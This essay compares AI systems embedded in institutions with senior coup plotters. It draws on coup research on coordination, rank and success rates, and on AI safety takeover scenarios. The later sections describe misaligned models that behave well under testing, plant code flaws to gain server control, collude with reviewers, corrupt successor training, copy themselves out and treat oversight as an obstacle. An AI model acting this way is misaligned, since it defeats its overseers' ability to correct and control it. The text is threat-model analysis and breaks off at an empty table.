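# AI Systems Inside Institutions Compared with Senior Coup Plotters

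## How a coup is decided, and what it means to embed an AI system

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by people within the state apparatus to remove the country's ruler. Generals, captains, sergeants and a few prime ministers have led coups, and generals succeed more often than sergeants. One explanation is that a general can more easily get other people to act together, because they already take his calls, believe what he tells them and assume that their colleagues will do the same.

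Companies and governments now give AI systems standing jobs. Such a system might run an AI laboratory's computing infrastructure, handle an organisation's messages, or prepare advice for a minister. If a system in one of these posts began to pursue aims that nobody intended, would the post help it as high rank helps a human plotter? Which kinds of access would come closest to a general's power to give orders? The answers depend first on how coups are won.

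### What counts as a coup

Powell and Thyne's 2011 dataset article, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compares the definitions of a coup in fourteen earlier studies and takes a middle course between them. The target must be the chief executive, so a revolt by Nepalese police over poor rations counts as a mutiny. The attempt must be illegal and overt, which excludes rumours and plots that were never carried out, but it need not involve any deaths. A coup succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne admit that this cut-off is "somewhat arbitrary".

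The perpetrators must be soldiers or other elites within the state apparatus. This clause keeps out popular revolutions, and it keeps out foreign armies: Tanzania's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 was no coup, whereas the overthrow of Iran's prime minister in 1953 was one, since Iranians carried it out even if it was unlikely to have happened without the CIA. Powell and Thyne let civilian officials in deliberately. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and failed because he could not win over the military. A dataset of soldiers' coups alone would miss cases like his and make coups look more successful than they are. (Naunihal Singh, the political scientist whose theory comes next, draws the line more tightly. His definition, which Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes at length, requires some part of the military, police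 or security forces to take part.)

Neither definition settles whether an AI system could be a perpetrator. A system that drafts orders inside a defence ministry is in practice within the state apparatus, but Powell and Thyne have in mind members of the armed services and the government, and software is not a member of either. It could equally be classed with the CIA in 1953, as a helper whose part matters only if insiders act. An AI laboratory is also usually a private company, so a takeover of its management would not be a coup under any definition. The comparison can still be made, because it concerns how a plotter gets other people to go along. But every coup statistic describes human beings with posts in a state, so anyone who applies a finding to software has to argue that it transfers.

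### Battles, elections and coordination games

The obvious account treats a coup as a small war. Its best-known work is Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, says this approach stresses secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill, and that the more competent side wins. A second account treats a coup as a violent election, in which both sides court the undecided and the more popular cause wins. Orbach recalls a historian of Nazi Germany who called the July 1944 plot against Hitler the country's last ballot, in which only the generals voted.

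Singh, who teaches at the US Naval War College, rejects both accounts in his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He disputes the battle account because both sides want to rule the same country intact, so they hold back, and the losing side mostly surrenders or runs. He disputes the election account using his interviews. Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes him describing 300 hours of conversation with participants in ten Ghanaian coup attempts, along with a statistical study of every attempt worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He found no reason to think that plotters hesitate when the public opposes them. According to Orbach, most of the officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with which side they took.

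The officers cared about who was going to win. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person has "an incentive to do what others are doing", as the political science site Good Authority quotes from his book. He uses the textbook version called the "battle of the sexes", as Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments, and each would rather sit through the other's choice than go out alone. Similarly, officers in a coup may care which side rules, but they care more about not ending up on the losing side. In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh said that officers fear being on the losing side and dragging the country into a civil war, as happened in Spain after a coup that neither side could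 finish. Some officers say afterwards that they backed the side that was starting to win even though they wanted the other side to win.

If that is how officers choose, a plotter's main task is to make victory look settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". Telling each officer privately that the government has fallen helps little, because he must also know that the others have heard it, that they know he has heard it, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and it can sway officers even if none of them believes the news. *Power Lies Trembling*, an online essay on Singh's book and two others, explains that an officer who thinks the victory announcement is a bluff should still go along with the coup if he expects his colleagues to believe it.

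*Power Lies Trembling* compares what the three accounts predict about radio stations, which plotters nearly always try to seize. If coups were battles, plotters would want the transmitter to direct their own troops and disrupt the government's. If coups were elections, they would use the airtime to explain why they deserve to rule. But according to Singh, they mostly broadcast the claim that they have already won. The same reasoning explains why they target parliaments and palaces, which have little military value but which everyone can see change hands.

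Two of Singh's cases show how information can outweigh force. In August 1991 the Soviet plotters included almost all the senior members of the government and had Boris Yeltsin surrounded in the Russian parliament. He gave speeches while his allies spread word that the coup was collapsing. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, called off the assault and lost. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings took power with fewer than a dozen armed men. The government had broadcast warnings about him and pleas not to cooperate with him, which helped him by revealing its fear.

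A quieter Ghanaian case matters more for the comparison with AI. By 1978 almost every senior commander wanted President Acheampong gone, but they could not act on their agreement because meeting together without him would have looked like a plot. Then Acheampong sent a general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, and a bloodless coup followed in the President's own office. The general had needed an unremarkable reason to bring his colleagues together, not extra soldiers, and his post gave him the standing to call the meetings.

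### One officer's choice

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an officer hears that a coup is under way and can resist it, stand aside or join. If he resists, he loses 4 if the coup wins (his career, perhaps his freedom) and nothing if it fails. If he stands aside, he loses 1 whichever side wins, since both will think a little less of him. If he joins, he loses nothing if the coup wins and 10 if it fails, because joining is treason. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds.

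| Choice | Cost if the coup wins | Cost if it fails | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | 4 | 0 | 4*p* |
| Stand aside | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Join | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *p*) |

Resisting has a lower expected loss than standing aside when 4*p* is less than 1, which means *p* is below 0.25. Joining has a lower expected loss than standing aside when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 0.9. Between those values, about two thirds of the range of possible beliefs, he does best to stay in his barracks. Even if he detests the plotters, he may stand aside because he is unsure of the outcome, doing nothing loses him little, and either of the other choices would be ruinous if he guessed wrong.

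Suppose a hundred such officers each command a unit, and the coup fails only if at least thirty of them resist. If they all put its chance of success at 0.1, they all resist and it fails. If a confident broadcast raises all their estimates to 0.3, none of them resists and the coup succeeds, even though none of them has joined it and they all still think it will probably fail.

If the plotters instead used extra firepower to double the threat, raising the penalty for resisting a successful coup to 8, the officer would resist only if he put the coup's chance of success below 0.125. At a belief of 0.1 he would still resist, and the coup would still fail. The bigger threat wouldn't produce any recruits either, because the choice between standing aside and joining doesn't depend on what happens to resisters. Force still matters in this model. Tripling the threat would have made him stand aside,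 and tanks outside the ministry also change what people believe about the coup's chances. But those beliefs are usually easier to change than the threat, and force has much of its effect by changing them.

This is why a minority can win a coup. Tom Davidson studies AI and the seizure of power at the research organisation Forethought. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he says that if two thirds of an army are loyal and know this about one another, they will beat a rebel third, but if they have no safe way to find out who else is loyal, they can lose to a tenth.

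The wide band of passivity depends on both sides forgiving bystanders. In the model in *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026), the winners purge the losers, and fence-sitters react by moving early instead of waiting. Something similar happens in the example if the penalty for standing aside when the coup wins rises from 1 to 3. The officer then resists up to a belief of 0.5 and joins from 0.75, so the passive band shrinks from 0.65 wide to 0.25. An officer at 0.4, who would have sat the coup out, now fights it, so plotters who frighten bystanders lose some of the inaction they were counting on.

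### How well the theory holds up

Singh's statistics are the weaker part of his case. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes that they rest on two correlates of success, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups, and that both can be explained in other ways. Higher-ranking plotters might simply have more hard power. If generals win because they command more guns, the comparison has little bearing on an AI system with a privileged post but no guns. The Rawlings and Yeltsin cases suggest that guns alone don't decide coups, but they are only two cases, and Singh chose them.

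The failed 2016 coup in Turkey is hard for the theory to explain. The plotters took over the state broadcaster and announced that they were in charge, but they lost after President Erdoğan reached the public through a phone held up to a television camera and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer decide a coup in a country with many channels. Singh replies, in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, that the plotters handled the broadcast badly because they left a rival channel running and had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. He says a general who shows his own face persuades people that he expects to win, since he would hardly take the risk otherwise. This is plausible, but if every failed broadcast is explained as a poor broadcast, no result can count against the theory. Rabinowitz has a similar complaint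 about Ghana in 1967, which Singh uses as evidence for the power of messaging even though loyal mid-level officers walked up to the plotters and arrested them.

Other critics think something else comes before the coordination game, and for Orbach it is ideology. The July 1944 plotters assured fellow officers that the whole army was with them, but this claim lost credibility once people learned that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers held much of the city centre, and some undecided officers were beginning to side with them until the emperor ordered the revolt put down. Taylor, in *Russia's Passive Army*, explains the Russian military's restraint in 1990s politics by the norms of its officer corps, so officers may sometimes stay in barracks because they think it is their duty, not because they have calculated the odds.

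These objections are weaker than they seem. A German officer who judged that soldiers would never follow a rebel while Hitler lived was forecasting what other people would do, which is what *p* stands for. Ideology and legitimacy determine officers' initial forecasts, and a plotter has to work with those. But the critics do show that a message doesn't change beliefs merely by reaching everyone. Its effect also depends on who is speaking and whether the listeners already accept that he is someone to obey.

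### Access and the authority to command

That last point bears directly on AI systems, but discussing it requires a few terms. An AI system is *embedded* when it has a standing role and permissions in an institution's daily work, such as sorting a ministry's correspondence every morning. A chatbot that an official consults now and then doesn't count. In *internal deployment*, the institution is the AI developer itself, which uses its own system for work such as writing code or running experiments. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at the same time, which has no parallel among generals. The system's *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. A system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

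The most important distinction is between access and command authority. *Access* is what a system is technically able to read, change or trigger, whether or not anyone recognises its right to do so. *Command authority* is the recognised right to give orders that others carry out without asking for reasons. People tend to confuse the two because senior people usually have both, but the coup cases show that they can be separate. The Turkish newsreader had access to a national audience but no authority, and the statement had little effect. The Japanese emperor had little access because he normally stayed out of the daily business of government, yet his order decided the matter. Juan Carlos of Spain had both in 1981, when he went on television in full uniform to oppose a coup and, in Singh's judgement, defeated it with that broadcast.

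A system that manages user accounts at an AI laboratory can lock a researcher out of the servers, but it doesn't have the authority to send her home. The head of security may not know how to lock an account, but when he orders it, someone does it, partly because that person assumes everyone else in the building would also obey. In the terms of the worked example, authority can change what a whole roomful of people believe about one another. Access lets its holder take particular actions, which affect people's beliefs only if people notice them and draw conclusions.

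Two things make access harder to separate from authority. First, a system that relays a commander's messages may be able to borrow some of his authority for as long as the recipients believe the messages are his. Second, where machines do the work, fewer people need to obey, so a system can do more with access alone. Davidson observes that Ghana's military rulers needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function, and that sufficiently capable AI could replace the people whose cooperation a regime now needs.

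It also matters whom the system is acting for. Davidson's report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar is about people who use AI to seize power, which is a different danger from a misaligned system acting for itself. When a person leads the plot, everyone else has to judge, as in any coup, whether he will win, and the AI system is one of his resources. When a misaligned system acts for itself, it is unclear what the bystanders would be coordinating on. They may not know that there is a side to join or resist, and if they did, few would have reason to expect their colleagues to support a piece of software. A system might avoid this problem by working through a human front man, or by acting where no one has to choose a side. Some cases will be hard to classify. If an executive has secretly arranged for a system to serve him alone, the system is acting for a person, but to his colleagues its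 behaviour could look exactly like misalignment.

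## What the coup record shows about senior plotters

Coups led from near the top of the state succeed more than twice as often as coups led from below. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found this by building a dataset of military coup attempts in every country from 1950 to 2017. They used newspaper archives and scholarly books to identify each attempt's leader and his position. Their definition of a coup is slightly narrower than Powell and Thyne's because the leaders must be officers of the regular armed forces, which rules out a civilian such as Mamadou Dia. They also count a coup as successful only if the plotters keep power for ten days, while Powell and Thyne require seven.

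A coup attempt is an *elite officer coup* if its leaders already belonged to the political elite, which includes defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the main armed services and members of ruling juntas. Every other attempt is a *combat officer coup*.

| Leaders | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
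| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

(Albrecht and colleagues give the totals, the number of combat officer attempts and the first two rates. The other figures follow by arithmetic.)

The division goes by political position rather than rank, because many poor countries have promoted so many officers that a general may have no say in politics. The political scientist Erica De Bruin's dataset goes by rank and covers 381 of the same coups. It lists a general among the plotters in 49 of the combat officer coups and no general in 40 of the elite officer coups, so the two methods disagree in nearly a quarter of the shared cases. Egypt has an example of each kind of disagreement. In 1952 General Naguib took part in the coup, but Colonel Nasser led it from outside the political elite, so it counts as a combat officer coup. Nasser was still a colonel when he pushed Naguib aside in 1954, but by then he sat in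 the ruling junta, so that coup counts as an elite one. Sorting by position is more useful for a comparison with AI, because software can hold a position but not a rank.

Singh sorts his coups by rank. Generals are usually the top, majors to colonels the middle, and everyone from private soldiers to captains the bottom. Of the 471 attempts in his data, 238 succeeded, and 197 came from the middle or the bottom. Like Orbach, he finds that the chance of success rises with the leaders' rank. The two datasets must share many coups, so this is hardly independent confirmation, but the pattern holds when the leaders are classified differently.

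### What a high post gives a plotter

Albrecht and colleagues attribute the gap to senior officers' greater ability to coordinate others, and cite Singh's view that junior plotters lack the "soft power" to present a coup as a fait accompli. That term is too vague to compare with anything a computer system might have, but past coups suggest that soft power consists of at least six separate advantages.

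The most obvious advantage senior plotters have is *routine obedience*. Soldiers carry out a superior's orders from habit and assume he has his reasons, so a general can move units whose officers don't know they are taking part in a coup. The habit was strong even among the lieutenants and captains who seized central Tokyo in February 1936. They had begun by assassinating political and military leaders, yet Orbach describes them as timid, almost paralysed, whenever they met a senior officer face to face.

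A high post also gives its holder *credibility*. When the head of an army announces that the army has taken over, listeners know he is in a position to tell. Thailand's coup of May 2014 involved no tanks, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. The army commander announced the takeover himself, and few people needed to see tanks to believe him. Hugo Chávez was only a lieutenant colonel when he tried to overthrow Venezuela's government in 1992. He had widespread support, but Singh, as summarised by Rabinowitz in The Strategy Bridge, attributes his failure to the plotters' garbled message. Credibility isn't always enough, though. In 2007 the Turkish army tried to influence the choice of a president by posting a statement on its website, in what became known as the "e-coup". The government called an early election and won it.

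*Reach* is the ability to get a message to everyone who matters at about the same time. In November 1951, Thai commanders who already dominated the government restored an older constitution and simply announced the change on the radio, which is why the episode is called the Silent Coup or the Radio Coup. Junior plotters have to capture the means of communication first. The soldiers who overthrew President Léon Mba of Gabon in February 1964 seized the post office and the radio station as well as the palace, according to the contemporary news digest *Gabon Revolt* (1964).

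Plotters also need *knowledge of others' leanings*, and asking is dangerous because anyone they sound out may report them. Senior officers hear their colleagues' complaints at work, and the Ghanaian general of 1978 could call meetings where his fellow commanders heard each other's complaints. The Cherry Blossom Society, a group of mid-ranking Japanese officers in the early 1930s, had to guess what others thought. It planned to kill Japan's entire political leadership with naval bombers and poison gas, but twice gave up when it became clear that senior generals had withdrawn their support or were about to resist.

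The *power to block messages* stops the other side from coordinating. In November 1960 a colonel and a lieutenant colonel attacked the South Vietnamese president's palace while their men took the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport. But the presidential guard held the palace, and the president's aides still got word to two infantry divisions outside Saigon, which surrounded the rebels. The Soviet plotters of 1991 included the head of the KGB, the security service that ran the government's telephone lines, so they cut off Gorbachev at his holiday home without storming an exchange.

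The sixth advantage, *power over appointments*, lets a plotter choose who will receive his orders later. Acheampong used it in Ghana in 1975, when he was already head of state, to remove mid-level officers and gather power to himself. Singh treats this as a coup against his own government. Rabinowitz objects that nearly every autocrat does the same and that calling it a coup makes the word meaningless. She is probably right about the word, but the episode still shows how useful control over appointments is. Rulers seem to recognize this. Jost and Mattingly's *Networks of coercion* (2025) traces 117,000 postings of Chinese officers between 1927 and 2014 to see which civilian politicians had ties to the military. Strong ties improved a politician's chances of joining the Central Committee, a large second-tier body, but harmed his chances of reaching the Politburo Standing Committee at the very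 top. Jost and Mattingly argue that leaders placate dangerous colleagues with lesser posts and keep them out of the ones from which they could mount a challenge. Turkish prime ministers made a different bargain after junior officers staged a successful coup in 1960. As Esen recounts in *Civil Military Relations in Turkey*, they kept a senior general in the presidency in return for his loyalty to parliamentary rule. They also worked with the high command to end the run of plots from the middle ranks.

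Some of these advantages depend on rank more than others. A signals clerk handles his commander's messages, so he can read them, send them to every unit or hold them back. This gives him some reach, some knowledge of what others think and some power to block. But he can't promote people or command them in his own name, because the institution doesn't recognise his right to do so.

### Does the post cause the success?

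The record contains only coups that somebody chose to launch, and ministers may choose differently from captains, so a gap of 47 percentage points doesn't prove that high posts help. This selection effect is central to Capozza's model, which assumes that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of hanging and then move at once. If so, the success rate would measure the odds plotters require before they act, and nothing about the governments they attack.

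Suppose a plotter gains *b* if the coup succeeds, loses *k* if it fails, and puts the chance of success at *p*. Launching is worthwhile when *pb* exceeds (1 − *p*)*k*, or when *p* exceeds *k*/(*b* + *k*). If he moves as soon as his chances reach that level, the success rate over many coups will equal *k*/(*b* + *k*). When the gain and loss are equal, this is one half, close to the 48% in the data.

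The same formula can be applied to each group separately. A success rate of 29% would mean that combat officers consider failure about 0.4 times as bad as success is good. A rate of 76.4% would mean that elite officers consider it 3.2 times as bad. It is believable that elite officers weigh failure more heavily, since a captain who becomes president rises much further than a defence minister who does, and the minister has more to lose. If so, the table would show that ministers are choosier than captains about when to attempt a coup, but not whether their posts help them succeed.

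Trends over time give the argument some support. According to the Institute for Advanced Study article, there were around a dozen coup attempts a year in the 1970s, and about half succeeded. By the 2010s there were four or five a year, but the success rate has hardly changed. This is what one would expect if plotters still required the same chance of success but found it less often. The working paper *coups and regimes* starts from a similar idea, that people attempt coups where they expect to succeed, and its statistical model corrects for this selection.

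Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, are more cautious about the same trend. They point out that fewer attempts could mean stronger governments, smaller rewards for plotters, or changes in what people know and how they coordinate. Their model separates the question of whether a coup is desirable from the question of whether it is feasible. An attempt takes place if success would benefit the participants on average. Each person then gets a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the government's strength, which Baker and colleagues write as θ, and decides whether to join. The coup succeeds if the share who join is at least θ. When the private estimates are very accurate, a standard result in this kind of game is that the government falls if θ is below *b*/(*b* + *k*). If gain and loss are equal, any government that half the potential participants could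 bring down does fall, even though each of them would have stayed at home had he expected the others to. (Real people may not reason this way. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave the theory only limited support.)

Everyone has equal weight in that model, so rank makes no difference. In Capozza's model, a person's weight comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra people add nothing. If he is right about weight, a thousand AI instances without arms, command or proximity would matter no more than a single instance.

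Choosiness can't explain the whole gap. A country has perhaps a few dozen elite posts, and hundreds or thousands of officers outside them. If elite officers held out for much better odds and their posts did nothing to improve those odds, they would hardly ever act, yet they led 40% of all attempts. They may have stronger motives, because they live among the quarrels at court and may fear dismissal. But a man with a stronger motive accepts worse odds, so he should fail more often. The only easy explanation for why so small a group both acts and wins so often is that it gets good opportunities more often.

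Sutton raised the alternative that those opportunities might come from guns rather than coordination. The data only partly support this. Singh describes his middle level, the majors and colonels, as the officers who command the fighting units, and in Albrecht and colleagues' data these officers mostly fall into the group that loses. A chief of staff usually has no battalion of his own and has to get colonels to move theirs, so most of his firepower depends on other people obeying him. Capozza likewise holds that plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rates. Physical closeness to the ruler is harder to rule out as an explanation. Coups succeed more often when the plotters capture the ruler, and a minister can walk into the ruler's office, an advantage that has little to do with persuading anyone.

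The way historians record coups may also exaggerate the gap. The young officers in Tokyo had sympathisers among the generals, who wavered and then dropped them when the coup stalled. Had it succeeded, some of those generals would probably have led the new government, and a researcher might well have recorded a victory for senior officers. Instead it failed, and captains and lieutenants took the blame. Albrecht and colleagues guard against this by looking for the real leader, as they did with Naguib and Nasser, but they admit that a two-way division poorly fits plots in which senior and junior officers work together.

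Senior plotters may also succeed partly because they seek smaller changes. An elite coup typically replaces the ruler and leaves the rest of the ruling group in place, while a combat officer coup threatens the whole group. Albrecht and colleagues estimate that a combat officer coup in an autocracy roughly doubles the likelihood of a transition to democracy, and they find no significant effect for elite coups. They don't use this finding to explain the difference in success rates, but it could contribute. A brigadier who expects to keep his job whichever side wins has little reason to fight. An AI system whose aims threatened everybody's position would not gain this advantage from its post.

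Orbach has a different worry, that Singh's evidence may describe Ghana better than it describes coups in general. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases are Ghanaian. His statistics begin in 1950, so they leave out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan and draw heavily on newly independent states. Albrecht and colleagues' regional counts allow a rough check. If elite officers and combat officers each succeeded at the same rate in every region, we would expect 82 successes in sub-Saharan Africa, 70 in the Americas, 36 in the Middle East and North Africa, and 34 in Asia. The actual numbers are 83, 71, 36 and 35. Europe is the exception, with four successes instead of the expected seven, but it had only 15 attempts. This is a weak test, because applying a single 48% success rate to all attempts would also come within about five of the actual number in every region. Still, nothing in the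 figures suggests that high posts are an advantage only in Africa. We can't use them to check Orbach's complaint about the years before 1950, because this dataset also starts in 1950.

Senior posts probably cause a good part of the gap between 76% and 29%. Nobody has shown how large a part, so treating the whole gap as the effect of a privileged position overstates the evidence.

### How little force can be enough

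*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) observes that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Some needed much less, as in Togo, where plotters overthrew the government on 13 January 1963 and President Sylvanus Olympio was shot dead outside the United States embassy. Time's *Togo* puts the country's army at 250 men, a single company. *West Africa's First Coup* (Skinner, 2019) examines three competing explanations of what happened. In one familiar account, Olympio's austerity led him to refuse to enlarge the army for Togolese soldiers returning from French service, and some of them turned on him. An LSE article (2013) quotes the political scientist Kenneth Grundy, who found no evidence that the plotters had definite plans for replacing the government.

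In Togo, a group with low rank, few men and no programme took over the state, which is a problem for any theory that treats seniority as essential. But Togo's army was so small that it had no second battalion whose commander had to guess what the others would do. A handful of armed men could decide the outcome before a coordination game began.

Gabon is a weaker example than it first appears. About 150 plotters took the capital on 17 February 1964 and made President Mba sign his resignation. No Gabonese force stopped them. France then flew in troops from Senegal and Congo to reinforce its local garrison, and they captured the rebels' camp after five hours of fighting in which at least 18 Gabonese soldiers died. Mba was president again on 20 February, according to *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964). The coup failed under both the seven-day rule and the ten-day rule. The plotters had won over or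 frightened everyone in the country whose choice depended on what his colleagues would do. But the French soldiers had no careers in the Gabonese army to protect, and expectations within that army gave them no reason to hold back.

### Three failures from inside

About 45 coups by elite officers failed between 1950 and 2017, so senior rank does not guarantee success. The Soviet coup of August 1991 is the most striking failure, because the plotters seemed to hold every advantage. They controlled the army, the police and the KGB, and had already isolated the president. According to Orbach, Boris Yeltsin's side spread rumours that the plotters were decrepit old men whose officers and soldiers were deserting in great numbers. The rumours mattered most for their effect on the plotters themselves, who stopped trusting their own troops and cancelled the attack on the parliament. A commander can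 make use of routine obedience only while he trusts it enough to give the order.

Turkey's plotters in July 2016 had 8,651 soldiers, 35 planes and 37 helicopters, according to a later count by the armed forces. They also took over the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*. Serving generals took part, but the chief of the general staff refused to endorse the coup even after the plotters took him hostage. This left them without the one officer who could speak for the army. The coup in Thailand two years earlier was roughly the reverse, because the army commander announced it himself and did not need tanks.

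Orbach takes the crowds in Turkey as evidence against Singh's view that civilians hardly matter once a coup is under way. The major opposition parties had also denounced the plotters. Singh could answer that the crowds mattered because soldiers saw them and drew conclusions about who would win. That answer fits his theory, but it concedes Orbach's practical point that people with no weapons or military post can change what soldiers expect. Since future plotters won't be able to silence the other side, Orbach expects them to recruit allies in the media before they start and try to persuade people that the government's news is false.

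The German plot of 20 July 1944 comes closest to the situation of an embedded AI system. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg was chief of staff to General Fromm, who commanded the Reserve Army, the force that trained replacements and garrisoned Germany. Stauffenberg had no authority to order a takeover of the country, but his office could send orders to military headquarters throughout Germany, and it had an approved emergency plan, codenamed Valkyrie, for putting down unrest at home. After his bomb went off at Hitler's headquarters, the conspirators issued the Valkyrie orders as if Hitler were dead. Fromm refused to join them once he heard that Hitler had survived, so they locked him up and sent orders in his name.

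For a few hours it partly worked. The orders came from the right office in the right form, and Orbach says that many officers were swayed by assurances that the whole army had joined. But the conspirators failed to take the radio stations, and Hitler's headquarters could still telephone the commanders who had received the orders. In the late afternoon, propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even supporters of the plot began to desert it. Stauffenberg could reach the commanders and use another man's authority, but he couldn't stop them from hearing from someone higher up. An AI system that drafted and sent a commander's orders would be in much the same position, and the recipients might obey it only until one of them phoned the commander.

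## The case that embedded AI systems hold a senior plotter's advantages

Stauffenberg could send the German army's emergency orders because he already worked in the office that issued them. Several writers on AI safety expect AI systems to hold similarly useful posts, and they worry about what a misaligned system could do in one. Their claims fit together into an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

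1. Institutions will give AI systems roles with wide permissions, because a system with narrow permissions gets less work done.
2. Some of these roles carry advantages that a high post gives a human plotter.
3. Instances of one model may share the same goals, so a misaligned instance would not have to recruit the others.
4. People will come to depend on the systems and find it hard to take their roles away.
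5. Misaligned systems could therefore act against an institution from inside, without first having to fight their way in.

The premises about permissions, shared goals and dependence all have defenders, but none of these writers sets out the argument in this form. The comparison with a senior plotter's rank is a reconstruction from scenarios that mostly don't mention coups. Its conclusion is only that misaligned systems would start with an advantage, and whether the systems will be misaligned is a separate question.

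Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on preventing misalignment, made an early version of the case in *What failure looks like*, posted in March 2019. He thought it likely that training would produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. He considered this more likely than the usual picture of a malicious machine that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. Holden Karnofsky's blog post *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* followed in June 2022. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* summarises his scenario as hundreds of millions of AIs turning on their employer when they are supposed to be doing scientific research, and objects that he leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of events. Karnofsky's AIs are dangerous mainly because there are so many of them. Later writers paid more attention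 to where the AIs work, especially the companies that build them.

### Why the permissions would be wide

The online essay *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* builds its argument on the difference between how companies protect themselves from their customers and from their own engineers. Facebook uses fixed, automated rules to ensure that nothing a user types into a post can open a stranger's private messages. But some of its engineers need access to the machines that store those messages, so Facebook guards against them by having other people review code and approve sensitive commands.

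According to the essay, security staff at AI companies often imagine restricting AI workers to small, carefully locked interfaces, as they do with users. The essayist expects this to fail because an AI that does an engineer's job will need an engineer's access. AI workers may also greatly outnumber the people checking them, as users do, so the company would have to manage both broad access and large numbers. The essayist is unsure that AI workers will need so much access. One reader thinks a company could get 80% of the benefit while granting 20% of the access. Another thinks companies will grant broad access anyway, because a system that does a whole job is cheaper and easier to build than a set of restricted ones.

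Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, describe what wide access might include at an AI developer. A system could read the company's code and learn how its safety checks work. It could also write the code that trains future models and deploy that code without human approval. They consider it plausible that one system would have several of these permissions, though they found no public evidence of what companies were granting. They note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, so a model can be in use inside a company for a long time before outsiders see it.

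Stix and colleagues use "privileged access" to mean the access that users have to an unreleased AI system. They discuss what the system itself can reach separately, under "affordances", so the phrase can mislead anyone looking for a parallel with rank. The two kinds of access overlap when AI systems are among the users, and they allow that AI systems might be the only users.

Safeguards may also be weaker inside the company. The report says they could be lower because safeguards often make a model less capable and because a company has less reputation at stake when only its own staff use the model. A summary by Apollo Research, the organisation behind the report, omits the "could" and lists "lower safeguards" as a feature of internal deployment. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) concludes that testing a model just before release is too late, because internal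 use could already pose an unacceptable risk of misalignment.

### From permissions to something like rank

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes how a model might use such a position in *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* (2024). He imagines a laboratory that trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a model that beats the best humans at almost every task done on a computer. During training the model learns a helpful persona, but it may also learn another that surfaces only sometimes. Users had already manipulated Bing Chat into producing such a persona, called Sydney, which made plans to gain power and threatened people. Ngo expects a misaligned persona in an AGI to be less impulsive. It would recognise that it can't affect the world during testing and behave well until the laboratory put it to work.

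The laboratory's researchers then start using the model to write code. It adds tens of thousands of lines a day and is as skilled as the best human hackers, so people would struggle to find a subtle flaw it had planted. It already has some permissions, and Ngo worries that it would use such flaws to gain more, up to an administrator's control of the servers. Other AI systems could review its code, but they might collude with it or fail in the same way, since an input designed to make one model misbehave can also work on an unrelated model. Once it controlled the servers, the model might corrupt its successor's training to give it different values, copy itself to another country, or alter the models that customers use.

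The model in Ngo's scenario starts out closer to the signals clerk than to a general. It has useful permissions but no authority, and it has to break the rules to get further. The scenario therefore supports only part of the argument's conclusion, because the model begins inside the institution but still has to break into the systems that matter most.

In Stix and colleagues' first threat scenario, the company itself promotes the AI system. Its developers give it the broad task of improving AI research, and it cuts the cost of training to a third. Impressed, they give it harder work, more computing power and more freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal delays and people who want to change its objective, and it comes to treat oversight as an obstacle. Whenever it quietly gets around a rule and does better work as a result, its training reinforces the habit. In the most extreme version,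 it comes to seek power for its own sake and secretly takes control of the company.

Ngo's model gains control by breaking in, and anyone who discovers the break-in will know something is wrong. Stix and colleagues' system gets most of its power from managers who are pleased with it, which is much closer to how an officer becomes a general. Its colleagues would therefore think it normal for the system to be running things. In the report, the system is given access, but a promotion could also give it some authority.

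Faster research would make the system harder to supervise. Stix and colleagues suppose that better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, and that AI systems doing the research would cut it to a ninth. A year's progress would then take six months. (They call this a tripling of the rate, but it is a doubling, because reaching a ninth would normally take two years.) The company would have less time to check each new model before it replaced the old one.

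None of these writers compares an AI system's permissions with the six advantages of rank, but their scenarios contain something like most of them.

| Advantage of rank | Possible equivalent for an AI system | Nearest source |
|---|---|---|
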